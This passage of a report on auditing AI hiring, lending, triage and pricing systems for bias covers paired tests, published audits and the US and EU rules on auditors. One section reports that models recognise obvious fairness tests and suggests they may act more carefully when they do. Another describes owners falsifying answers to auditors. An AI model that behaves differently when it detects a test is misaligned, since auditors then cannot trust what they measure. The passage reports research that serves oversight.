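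Salary estimates, by contrast, favoured men. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs, one for every combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups. Five models, most of them older, estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The average estimate was higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

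However, these versions also differed in wording, with words such as "decisive" in men's CVs and "empathetic" in women's. In a follow-up with 300 CVs, Keita and colleagues varied the wording separately. The male-coded wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations tested, while a male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four. A tester who changed only the names would therefore have found a smaller and less consistent gap.

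Studies may disagree partly because they test different types of decision. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) cites earlier research in which the same two models preferred women when choosing between candidates but gave them lower salaries. Researchers who report that a model "favours women" should therefore specify which decision they tested.

### Medical tests and the noise floor

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and the rate at which it does so is its noise floor. Suppose a model changes its triage decision in 12% of cases when the tester changes the patient's sex, and in 10% when the tester repeats the prompt unchanged. Most of the 12% is then probably noise. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites measurements for six models, with noise floors from 2.5% to 23.7%.

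This makes some triage results hard to interpret. In an earlier test of five commercial models by the same researchers, changing the patient's sex altered between 9.9% and 43.8% of emergency triage decisions. Repeating the same test without any change can produce a difference as large as the lower figure. Another triage study, which took patients' outcomes into account, found that models changed patients' priority in harmful ways when their records mentioned psychiatric history, homelessness or substance use, but not because of race, language or insurance, so a test limited to race and sex would have missed the problem.

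Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations on 56 pain treatment cases. They compared patients of four races and both sexes with a white man who had the same symptoms. After correction for multiple tests, none of the 1,386 comparisons in the larger of their two studies was statistically significant. Pain ratings were equivalent to within one point on a ten-point scale. The results for opioids were less conclusive because the smaller study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

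The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's race or sex. The white male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings, although differences in software and prompt format may have contributed to this variation.

### Rating, ranking and disguised tests

Lukk tested whether the format of a test could reverse its result. Fourteen models judged 600 fictitious requests for help with medical bills, rent or education. When the models rated requests one at a time on a five-point scale, Black, Hispanic and Asian claimants scored slightly higher than white claimants, by at most 0.09 points. When the models ranked requests side by side, Asian claimants ranked 0.067 places below white claimants, and Black claimants did not differ significantly from white claimants.

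The race gap also depended on how obvious the comparison was. When the requests were identical except for the names, most models divided $10,000 equally. The average gap rose from $36 to $121 when the requests also described different situations, which disguised the purpose of the test. One explanation is that models behave more carefully when a prompt looks like a fairness test, but equal shares are also the right answer to identical requests.

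### The Audit Decides the Verdict

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to three commercial models (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra) and two open ones (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3). For each field, they presented each of 12 fictitious profiles under 40 names that signalled race and sex.

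The models rated each profile from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it and ranked applications in sets of four, with ties allowed. Some sets contained the same application under four names. In the disguised sets, the applications differed in quality, and the researchers rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at every quality level and position. They chose their main test before collecting any data.

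The reversal did not appear. The study compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with white applicants, and women with men, in three fields and three formats. None of these 36 comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the models shortlisted 56% of applicants. The rate for Black applicants was 0.2 percentage points lower than for white applicants, an impact ratio above 0.99.

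A gap that is not statistically significant may still exist, so Vohra and Ravikiran also used equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out a gap larger than a margin chosen in advance. The margins were the gaps Lukk published, 0.09 rating points and 0.067 ranking places.

| Field | Rating gap, Black minus white (95% interval) | Rating gap of 0.09 points ruled out? | Ranking penalty of 0.067 places ruled out? |
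|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | +0.047 (0.002 to 0.092) | Yes | Yes |
| Lending | +0.045 (0.016 to 0.074) | Yes | No |
| Medical triage | +0.003 (−0.015 to 0.021) | Yes | No |

Hiring passes the equivalence test even though its 95% interval reaches 0.092, because the test uses a narrower 90% interval. The hiring result for rankings also depends on 3,000 extra rankings that the researchers requested after seeing the first results. The data do not prove that the models treat Black and white applicants identically. In hiring and lending, the intervals suggest a small advantage for Black applicants in ratings, though it was not statistically significant after the correction.

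To check that the method could detect a gap, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial gaps to the triage rankings. The analysis recovered 96% of the largest, but its estimates for the two smallest were compatible with zero. The study does not show what happens when a prompt forbids ties, or when an applicant's dialect or photograph reveals their group. Most runs had the models' reasoning switched off, and 12 profiles per field cover few of the applications an employer would receive.

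The estimated effect of application order was at least as large as that of race or sex. The first application in a disguised set gained 0.11 places, which in standardised units was about twice the largest demographic effect, but the estimates were too uncertain to establish that the order effect was larger.

Rewording the instructions at first seemed to create a gap of 0.32 rating points against Black applicants. The researchers then found that Black names had appeared on weaker applications in this part of the test, so it had not compared like with like as planned. Once they corrected the mistake, the effect disappeared.

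Vohra and Ravikiran also examined whether models recognise fairness tests. They showed each model a request it had received earlier and asked about its purpose. The models identified all the obvious comparisons as fairness tests when given a list of possible answers, and 89% when answering in their own words. For disguised comparisons, they identified 70% with the list and 2% without it. The list seems to have suggested the answer, because models also chose "fairness test" for 74% of the sets in which race and sex did not vary at all. Disguising a test therefore appears to work, but a tester who used only the multiple-choice question would have concluded the opposite.

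The models gave tied ranks to every set of otherwise identical applications, even when the only difference was a hobby or neighbourhood. A tie between a Black and a white applicant with the same CV therefore does not show that the model would treat them equally in a realistic ranking. The study could not determine whether the models tied the applications because they recognised the test or because matching applications deserve equal ranks.

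### Finding gaps with fewer questions

Tests with tens of thousands of prompts are expensive, and a provider may limit how many questions an outsider can ask. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) presents a method that needs fewer questions because it chooses each one based on the earlier answers.

In their loan example, the tester picks one man and one woman at random from a pool of applicants. The bank reports only the difference between its two decisions: +1 if it approves only the man, −1 if it approves only the woman, and 0 if it approves or rejects both. Suppose 100 pairs produce 30 results of +1, 10 of −1 and 60 of 0. The estimated gap in approval rates is (30 − 10)/100, or 20 percentage points. The man and woman in a pair may have different finances, so this measures the overall gap in approval rates, not the effect of sex alone.

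A tester who chooses pairs at random wastes questions on cases whose answers they could have predicted. With the adaptive method, the tester keeps track of every pattern of group differences that fits the answers so far, then asks about a pair for which those patterns imply different answers. For instance, if the patterns differ only for applicants with low incomes, the next question will be about them. To list the possible patterns, the tester has to assume what type of model the bank uses.

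Ajarra and Basu tried the method on three small datasets, covering reoffending, credit and students. After 1,000 questions, it usually estimated the gap more accurately than random sampling or reconstructing the model, though reconstruction was sometimes almost exact. It also indicated where gaps were largest, such as among people with several previous arrests in the COMPAS data.

A model owner might give false answers to hide a gap. In a more robust version of the method, the auditor asks about several similar pairs and uses the most common answer, which works if fewer than half the answers are misleading. In one COMPAS test, an owner who could falsify up to 40% of answers raised the estimation error only from 0.019 to 0.021. The experiments did not include language models, whose possible patterns of behaviour are much harder to list.

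### Pricing algorithms with deterministic output

Insurers and lenders also use algorithms to set prices, most of which are deterministic, so the same customer details always produce the same price. Testers usually fit a regression to estimate how much more one group pays after accounting for legitimate risk factors. The ordinary significance test treats price differences the regression cannot explain as random noise.

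*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) shows why this can mislead. A deterministic algorithm has no random noise, so the unexplained differences arise because the regression is simpler than the insurer's formula. For example, the regression may omit a surcharge in certain districts. If these districts have many minority residents, the ordinary standard error can be too large or too small. The remedy is the sandwich estimator, a standard error that allows the size of the unexplained differences to vary with customers' characteristics.

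Huang and Hooker applied the corrected test to quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois. After accounting for average local risk and whether the zip code was in Chicago, every insurer charged the same driver $34 to $158 more a year in zip codes where at least half the residents were not white. The ordinary test would also have found these gaps, but its standard errors were wrong. The corrected standard errors were 1.8 times as large for some insurers and 0.7 times as large for others.

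The correction mattered more when the researchers looked for proxies. A tester estimates the effect of local risk on prices twice, first without and then with data on residents' ethnicity. If the estimate falls from 0.50 to 0.40, a fifth of the apparent effect of risk came from its link with ethnicity. Both estimates use the same prices, so their errors largely cancel out when the tester subtracts one from the other, but the standard formula treats them as independent. The change was significant for none of the 34 insurers with the standard formula and for all of them with the corrected one. For 16 insurers, it exceeded the researchers' threshold of 10%.

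They also recommend equivalence tests, which an insurer passes only by showing that the gap is within an agreed tolerance. If the sample is too small to show this, the result counts as insufficient information, not as a pass. No Illinois insurer passed with a tolerance of 5% of the average premium, about $18.50.

The results do not prove that any insurer discriminated unlawfully. They concern one fictitious driver, a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit, and compare neighbourhoods rather than individual customers. The insurance industry also disputes that average local losses adequately measure each company's risk.

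### Auditing one decision at a time

A rejected applicant cannot learn from a gap between groups whether their own result would have been different. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) applies the paired test to single decisions. The method replaces an applicant's protected characteristics with those of the most favoured group, leaves everything else unchanged and recalculates the score.

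One applicant in the Adult income data, a non-white woman over 40, scored 28, below the threshold. With her protected characteristics changed, she scored 66 and passed. The method attributes about 10 points of the difference to sex, 7 to age and 5 to race. These add up to only 22 of the 38 points because the explanation comes from a separate, simpler model of the scores. An applicant who wants to challenge a decision could rely on the new score, but the breakdown by characteristic is only approximate.

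The method can help reviewers with limited time. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest changes in score found 55% of the people whose rejection depended on a protected characteristic, compared with 6% when reviewers looked at members of disadvantaged groups. Finding 80% of them still required reviewing about a third of all decisions. The comparison also favours the method, because it defines a harmful decision by the same change of characteristics that the method uses to rank cases.

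Correcting every decision that changed narrowed the overall gap but did not close it. The impact ratio for women rose from 0.08 to 0.45 but stayed far below 0.8 because education and working hours acted as proxies for sex. Barach also trained the scoring model directly on sex, race and age. Many real hiring systems do not use these as inputs, so someone testing them would first have to decide which proxies to change.

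An employer can limit alerts by setting a minimum change in score that triggers a review. Barach found that a threshold tuned on one dataset worked poorly on another, though the paper gives no figures. Barach recommends tuning the threshold again for each deployment using local data.

### Real applicants, thresholds and users

A provider can run all these tests before release, but the standard paired test mainly detects direct discrimination. Suppose the retailer's CV scorer marks down career breaks. Emily and Greg have identical CVs, including the same two-year break, so they receive the same score and the paired test finds no gap. Among the retailer's real applicants, more women than men have taken a break, and the system selects fewer women. To detect this, the provider needs selection rates for a realistic mix of applicants, which invented pairs do not provide.

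A test can also use a different threshold from the employer's. Gao and colleagues tested models for racial bias that advanced between 13% and 91% of applicants, while a popular employer may interview 5%. The provider can make the test more realistic by using the employer's adverts, prompt and selection rate. Young and Matthews recommend testing every configuration that will be used, since a new model or setting can change the answers.

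Tests of the model alone also leave out the recruiter, who may follow biased advice or overrule it. If a recruiter always pastes in CVs in alphabetical order, any advantage of being listed first goes to applicants whose surnames come early in the alphabet. A careful tester rotates the order so that it doesn't distort the comparison, and would therefore miss this advantage.

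## How an independent audit is carried out

Controlled tests with invented applicants leave out a deployer's real applicants, threshold and recruiters. An auditor can examine all three if the companies involved cooperate. Testing is only one stage of an audit, and some auditors run no tests of their own.

### Stages of an audit

Suppose the retailer from the earlier example hires an auditor to examine its CV scorer. They first agree on the audit's scope, including the software version, jobs, groups of applicants and period it will cover. *Checklist for AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell, 2023), a report for the European Data Protection Board, distinguishes the model, the system and the process. The model is the trained algorithm, the system is the technology around it, and the process runs from the arrival of an application to the use of the final decision. An auditor who examined only the model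 would not find out that recruiters stop reading after the first page of the ranking.

The auditor then turns a law or standard into criteria. According to Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, an auditor must be able to decide from the evidence, without ambiguity, whether the company meets each criterion. "The scorer treats women fairly" is too vague. A usable criterion can concern outcomes, such as "The impact ratio for women was at least 0.8 over the past year", or procedures, such as "The retailer calculated the impact ratio for women and justified any figure below 0.8". With a ratio of 0.6 and a good justification, the retailer would fail the first criterion and pass the second.

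The criteria should also specify how the auditor will decide when there is little evidence. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares an audit to a statistical test, which starts from a presumption that one side has to disprove. With a small sample, the scorer will usually pass if the auditor presumes that it treats men and women alike, and usually fail if the auditor presumes a gap that the retailer has to disprove.

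Next, the auditor collects evidence. Under Galdon Clavell's checklist, auditors record whether documents such as impact assessments and data-sharing agreements exist, and ask for a justification if they don't. The auditor also interviews staff and obtains records of applicants. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women applied, and the scorer advanced 480 of the men and 360 of the women. The impact ratio, which is the women's rate of advancement divided by the men's, is 0.75. Suppose further tests show that the scorer gives lower scores to applicants with career breaks, which are more common among the women. To check that the records come from the current software, the auditor can rerun a sample of the applications and compare the scores.

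The auditor's report should give the scope, the criteria, the results and anything the auditor could not examine. The provider then corrects the model, and the auditor tests it again. The auditor should not design the correction, because they would then have to judge their own work. A new version of the model or a change in the applicants can make the results outdated, so the auditor has to repeat the audit.

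Galdon Clavell points out that an audit starts from an existing system, so it does not prompt anyone to ask whether the system should exist. No later stage can remove this limit.

### Internal, commissioned and uninvited audits

Cen and Alur distinguish three types of auditor. Internal auditors work for the organisation they examine. External auditors are outsiders hired by the organisation under a contract that usually sets the scope of the audit. Third-party auditors have no such contract, and may be regulators, journalists or non-profit groups. Many companies also call a hired auditor a "third party", so readers cannot tell from the label who paid for the audit.

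Internal auditors can see the most and act the earliest. For instance, the hiring software company Eightfold describes in *Rethinking interviews* running simulated interviews in which it varied the candidate's race and gender. But *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible or independent, partly because companies rarely share the results.

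Hired auditors can get similar access, but they depend on the client for it and for their fee. Uninvited auditors, such as ProPublica when it investigated the COMPAS reoffending score, choose their own questions and can publish what they find. They usually have to work from public records, a system's outputs or data that users donate. Their independence also has a practical benefit, because a company can make its system look better to an auditor than to its users.

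### What each level of access can reveal

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a system and observe the outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's internal workings. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) adds a category of "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, documents, details of deployment and the company's own test results. Auditors can also use records of real decisions, which are often the most important source of evidence for indirect discrimination.

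| Access | Discrimination it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Different scores for applications that differ only in a name or another chosen detail | The gap among real applicants, and faulty labels |
| Records of real decisions | Gaps in selection rates, including those that proxies cause | The cause of a gap, and groups that nobody recorded |
| Model internals | Reliance on proxies, and internal signals of group membership | The employer's threshold and recruiters' behaviour |
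| Training data, documents and staff | Faulty labels, missing groups, and use for the wrong job | The size of the gap in practice, and departures from written procedures |

Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, which means being able to submit inputs to a system and observe its outputs. The auditor can attribute a difference in outputs to the system itself, whereas a skewed dataset does not always produce a skewed model. Auditors can run black-box tests before release and reuse them when the developer replaces the model. The tests also cost relatively little and do not expose trade secrets.

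Paired tests are not always enough, as Cen and Alur accept. The hospital algorithm that predicted costs did not use race as an input, so two invented patients with identical records would have received the same score whatever their race, and a paired test would have found no difference. The auditor needed either patients' health records or a document showing that the label was cost.

More access does not always make an audit better. The hiring company pymetrics let auditors inspect its source code, but the code alone does not show who applies for a job or what an employer does with the scores. An auditor may also need access to several companies, because many providers build their products on another company's language model, as Diakopoulos (2026) notes in *Auditing AI Behavior*. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* recommends that auditors disclose what access they had, because readers need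 to know this to interpret the results.

### The audit of Eightfold's AI Interviewer

A published audit of Eightfold's AI Interviewer, which conducts screening interviews, shows how these choices work in practice. A language model writes questions based on the job description and the candidate's CV, and a synthetic voice asks them. Software transcribes the answers. Another language model then scores the transcript from 0 to 5 on each of several criteria, and hiring managers see only the average.

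Eightfold hired BABL AI, an auditing firm in Iowa, to do the bias audit that New York City's Local Law 144 requires. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2026), dated June 29, reports a pass in all three sections: disparate impact, governance, and risk assessment.

Eightfold, not BABL AI, tested the product in May 2026. BABL AI's auditors inspected Eightfold's documents, interviewed its employees, observed parts of the analysis and looked at samples of the test data. The evidence that Eightfold had assessed the risks consisted of screenshots from its risk register, meeting minutes and statements from the staff who maintain the register.

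The auditors base their main results on the scoring rate, which they define as the share of a group that scores at or above the overall median.

| Groups | Source of data | People or simulated interviews | Scoring rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Real interviews | 1,250 | 75.4% | 1.00 |
| Women | Real interviews | 395 | 74.7% | 0.99 |
| Over 40 | Real interviews, inferred ages | 121 | 80.2% | 1.00 |
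| Under 40 | Real interviews, inferred ages | 2,759 | 72.3% | 0.90 |
| Seven racial and ethnic groups | Simulated interviews | 238 each | 65.1% to 67.6% | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| Fourteen combinations of sex and ethnicity | Simulated interviews | 119 each | 64.7% to 68.9% | 0.94 to 1.00 |

"Pass" meant that Eightfold had met BABL AI's criteria, most of which concern procedures. Eightfold had to calculate the impact ratios correctly and justify any below 0.8. A tool with a ratio of 0.6 could therefore have passed if the auditors had accepted the justification. None of the published ratios came close to that, so this rule did not affect the result. BABL AI also states that it did not certify the model as free of bias or decide whether the New York law covers it.

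The figures on race come entirely from simulated interviews, because Eightfold had too few real records. A language model played candidates with 12 personas, such as "anxious" and "evasive", and only the candidate's name indicated ethnicity. Like other paired tests, this one cannot show how real applicants from different groups score. It also cannot show whether the transcription software makes more mistakes with some accents. The report does not state whether the model that scored the transcripts saw the names. If it did not, similar scores across ethnic groups would be unsurprising. BABL AI drew attention to the simulated data in its opening letter but did not change its opinion because of them.

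The gender figures come from real interviews, but they leave out the 1,235 applicants (out of 2,880) whose gender Eightfold did not know. The published totals imply that about 69% of these applicants reached the median, compared with 75% of those whose gender was known. Even if all of them were women, the impact ratio would still be above 0.9. It could fall below 0.8 only if the women among them scored much worse than the men.

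The definition of the scoring rate is a more serious problem. About 73% of the applicants scored at or above the median. No more than half can score strictly above a median, so more than a fifth must have scored exactly the median. The city's rule, which BABL AI quotes in its glossary, counts only people above the median, but the report does not give the rates under that definition. If 48% of men and 36% of women were above the median, the impact ratio would be 0.75, and the published figures could still be the same.

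The report also does not show what happens when an employer interviews only the top 5% or changes the questions. Employers can edit the job descriptions, questions and scoring criteria, but Eightfold tested its most common job descriptions with the default questions and criteria. The report does not show whether high scorers do the job well either, so readers cannot calculate error rates from it.

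BABL AI's criteria required an analysis of statistical uncertainty, but the public report contains no margins of error. The omission matters little for gender, because the published numbers give a 95% interval of about 0.93 to 1.06 for the impact ratio, excluding people of unknown gender.

The report has an editing mistake that could mislead a job applicant. It lists disability, religion, sexual orientation and five other traits under a heading for categories the analysis covered. Eightfold's *AI Interviewer, audited for bias. Published in full* (2026) lists the same traits as not assessed. That page opens with the product's passing result, but it also explains the simulated data and links to the full report.

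### Who pays, who chooses and who sets the criteria

Eightfold paid for the audit, and BABL AI wrote the criteria. BABL AI states that its fee did not depend on the result and that it follows the independence rules of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on financial auditing. Such a fee removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an auditor may still want the client to come back. BABL AI (2023) had already audited Eightfold's Matching Model, and Eightfold's *Our bias audit results, published in full* (2026) reports that BABL AI audited it again in March 2026. Nothing suggests that the prospect of repeat work affected the result, but a reader cannot rule it out from a report that the auditor wrote using its own criteria.

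Preparation before an audit can also make a pass less informative. BABL AI's *Conducting third-party audits for automated employment decision tools* explains that the firm asks prospective clients whether they have done enough testing, and gives guidance to those that haven't. The audit begins only after this, and its possible results are "pass", "minor remediations" and "fail". This preparation may improve clients' testing, but companies likely to fail may never be audited. The firm admits that companies can still lie, hide problems or alter test results in ways its auditors can't detect.

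BABL AI's staff have given different reasons for choosing between checking a client's tests and running new ones. In *How Do You Actually Conduct a Bias Audit?*, Brown (2026), the firm's chief executive, describes direct testing by the auditor as more thorough. Lam and colleagues, who include Brown, agree that it protects better against rubber-stamping. But they prefer to check the client's tests, partly because auditors who run the tests may lack the distance to judge how rigorous they were. That risk is real but seems smaller than the risk of relying on the client's tests, because an auditor has less to gain from a favorable result than the company that sells the product.

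Financial auditors are also paid by the companies whose accounts they check, but other safeguards limit this conflict of interest. Accountants share detailed standards, so an auditor cannot write new criteria for each client. Public bodies, such as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in the US and the Financial Reporting Council in the UK, oversee the auditors. Lam and colleagues suggest borrowing several measures for AI audits, including limits on selling other services to the same client and legal liability for false assurance. They also mention letting the government choose the auditor, which would go further than ordinary financial auditing.

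A clean opinion on a company's accounts means that they present its finances fairly, not that the company is profitable. Similarly, BABL AI's opinion concerns Eightfold's testing and the results it reported. But investors can read the accounts and judge the profits for themselves, while a job applicant may see only a few ratios. According to Lam and colleagues, most AI auditors publish neither their results nor their procedures, often because of confidentiality agreements with clients.

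### Professional standards

BABL AI notes in its letter that no generally accepted standards exist for auditing algorithms. The firm instead follows ISAE 3000, an international standard that accountants use for assurance on matters other than past financial statements. It covers how auditors plan their work, gather evidence, maintain independence and report their conclusions. It also requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, but it does not specify which fairness measure to use or how large a gap is acceptable.

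Under this standard, BABL AI aims for "reasonable assurance," a high level of confidence but not a guarantee, that a client's statements contain no material misstatement. The assurance covers only those statements, so assurance that simulated interviews produced a ratio of 0.97 does not extend to real applicants.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. A certifier checks whether a company has working procedures for matters such as risk, responsibility and monitoring. A certificate does not replace an audit of outcomes, because two certified companies could both follow good procedures and still sell hiring tools with very different impact ratios.

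### Conformity assessment in the EU

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems, but it does not require an independent audit for most of them. In a conformity assessment, someone checks before release that the system meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For hiring tools and most of the other uses that the Act lists by name, the provider can carry out the assessment itself, as Brown also points out.

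Notified bodies, independent organisations that EU countries designate, assess some other systems, including certain biometric systems and medical devices. Verma and colleagues overstate the role of these bodies by describing them as responsible for hiring and education software too.

After the assessment, the provider signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. The mark on a CV scorer will therefore mean that the provider considers its own product compliant. A hiring tool can reach the EU market without any outsider having examined it, although national authorities can investigate later and an employer can ask for an independent audit before buying.

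### California's laws on AI auditors

California has started to regulate AI auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, on September 9, 2026. The final text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly does not require companies to have their systems audited, although the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests that they must.

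AB 1405 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", which assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. An audit done solely for New York City's law, like the one of AI Interviewer, would not be a covered AI audit.

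The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets several rules on independence:

- Auditors may accept a reasonable fee from the company they audit, but may not have other interests likely to impair their independence.
- They may not evaluate systems or procedures that they materially helped to design, develop or run.
- People who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months may not work on its audit.
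- People working on an audit may not seek or accept a job with the company until their part in it ends.

The last rule is weaker than in an earlier draft, which barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit. An auditor who hopes for a job there can now take one as soon as the audit is finished. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's independence rules instead.

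AB 1405 also requires the auditor to report the audit's scope, results and limitations, including important gaps in the evidence or access, and to keep supporting records for at least ten years. These rules would improve on much current practice. But the auditor does not have to give the report to anyone except the company, and no one has to publish it. People can report an auditor's misconduct to the state, which can remove the auditor from the register.

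SB 813 covers a more select group, "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must publish criteria for this status by January 1, 2028. The organisations may charge the companies they assess, but the payment must not depend on the result. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through the law is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

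The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed both laws because it feared separate Californian standards would add to a patchwork of rules, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported the laws. BABL AI reports that its chief executive testified in favour of AB 1405. Auditors have a commercial interest in such laws because formal status may help them win clients and future laws could make audits compulsory. An analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that the laws were a first step towards further audit requirements.

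### False assurance or useful information

Critics fear that audits can make a system look safer than it is. An employer may read "pass" as proof that a tool is fair and stop checking it. If the audit was weak, applicants could be worse off than with no audit, because without one the employer would have remained cautious. The accounting scholar Michael Power has also described how people who distrust a company have to trust its auditor instead, and then want someone to audit the auditor. Lam and colleagues call this a "regress of mistrust."

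Diakopoulos replies, in effect, that critics are wrong to expect an audit itself to make a company accountable. An audit produces information that regulators, courts, journalists and the public can use to hold the company accountable, and better evidence makes the findings harder for the company to dispute.

The AI Interviewer audit supports both views. A reader who sees only the word "pass" can't tell that the race data were simulated or that Eightfold tested its own product. But the full report discloses both facts and includes enough numbers to estimate the scores of the people it left out. Employers who read it could ask Eightfold for the rates strictly above the median, or test the tool with their own questions and threshold. A rejected applicant could use it to identify groups that nobody tested. If the report were not published, which AB 1405 allows, only the company could ask such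 questions.

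## What New York City's mandatory bias audits reported

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a bias audit every year and post a summary online. California's AB 1405 does not require employers to publish their audit results. Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023, and three groups of researchers and the state's auditors have since examined how it works.

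### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a simple output, such as a score or ranking, and that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits "substantially assist" to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule another conclusion, such as a recruiter's.

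Suppose two employers buy the same CV scorer. The law applies to the one that gives the score 40% of the weight and splits the rest equally between an interview and references, but the one that gives all three equal weight needs no audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) found that providers had lobbied for narrower definitions. Civil society groups wanted the city to drop the "substantially assist" test, but the city kept it.

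### What an audit must calculate

For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios for two sexes, seven racial and ethnic groups, and their 14 combinations, which makes 23 ratios. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor uses the scoring rate instead, which is the share of each group that scores above the sample median. The audits do not cover age or disability, and the auditor may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

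The employer must publish these figures along with the size of each group, the source of the data, the number of applicants whose group is unknown and the date it started using the tool. It must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool on them, but it doesn't have to offer them another form of assessment. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

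The law sets no minimum impact ratio and does not require an employer to repair or stop using a tool that gets a bad result. *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, in the Rules of the City of New York, gives the example of an invented tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". In the example, 75% of Hispanic men and 25% of Asian women score above the median, which gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer that published this result would have met its duty to report, though applicants could still sue it for discrimination. The rule does not require a margin of error, even though the example includes only 12 Asian women and the ratio would have been 0.44 if one more of them had scored above the median.

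The scoring rate can also miss a large gap, because impact ratios change with the threshold. A tool could have a published ratio of 1 at the median and still fail the four-fifths rule at the higher threshold an employer uses. In a comment on the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023), the auditing firm Holistic AI warned that scores clustered around two values could make the measure misleading.

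### A search of 391 employers

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested whether job seekers could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs.

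The search, together with a follow-up survey, found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had posted both.

A missing report does not prove that an employer broke the law. The employer may not use an automated tool, may have decided that its tool is outside the law's scope, may not have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have an audit that it chose not to publish or posted where the students didn't look. Similarly, an employer may have emailed its notice to candidates, and the students would not have seen it because they did not apply for jobs. Only some of these explanations involve a breach, and an outsider cannot tell which applies. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers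 that answered their survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and another had stopped using automated tools for jobs in the city.

The published results looked good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But employers with poor results have a reason to hide them. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for not publishing at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. Several auditors told the researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had removed a report with ratios below 0.8 before the researchers began their search, though nobody outside the company knows why. The published ratios therefore cannot show how the city's hiring tools perform in general, or whether the law has reduced discrimination.

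### Interviews with auditors

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners, mostly audit providers, between July 2023 and January 2024. They invited 42 people, and some auditors with published reports declined, so the interviews show what problems occur but not how often.

Auditors often had difficulty getting data. The law binds employers, but the provider of the tool often holds the records, and some providers refused to release them or cited non-disclosure agreements. Some clients had never recorded applicants' sex or ethnicity and wrongly concluded that their tools could not be biased. One client without data on sex assumed that half of its applicants were women because about half of the US population is female. That assumption cannot reveal a gap between men and women, because it does not show which of the selected applicants were women.

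The auditors also said that audits are easy to manipulate. The city gives little guidance on choosing a sample, and one interviewee said an auditor acting in bad faith could pick records that produced excellent results. None of the interviewees said they had done this. They disagreed about who counts as independent, and some reported that employers had used another department of their own company as the auditor.

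Most of the auditors supported the law's aims but thought it worked poorly. They also saw some benefits. One auditor's clients documented their AI systems and discussed them with staff for the first time because of the audit. Such changes could matter more than the published ratios, but the interviews provide no evidence that these changes made hiring fairer.

### Results from 116 audits

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) assembled the largest collection of these audit reports. Over about 18 months they found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one position. The reports came from 31 organisations, including about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. The city has no central register, and some employers replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address.

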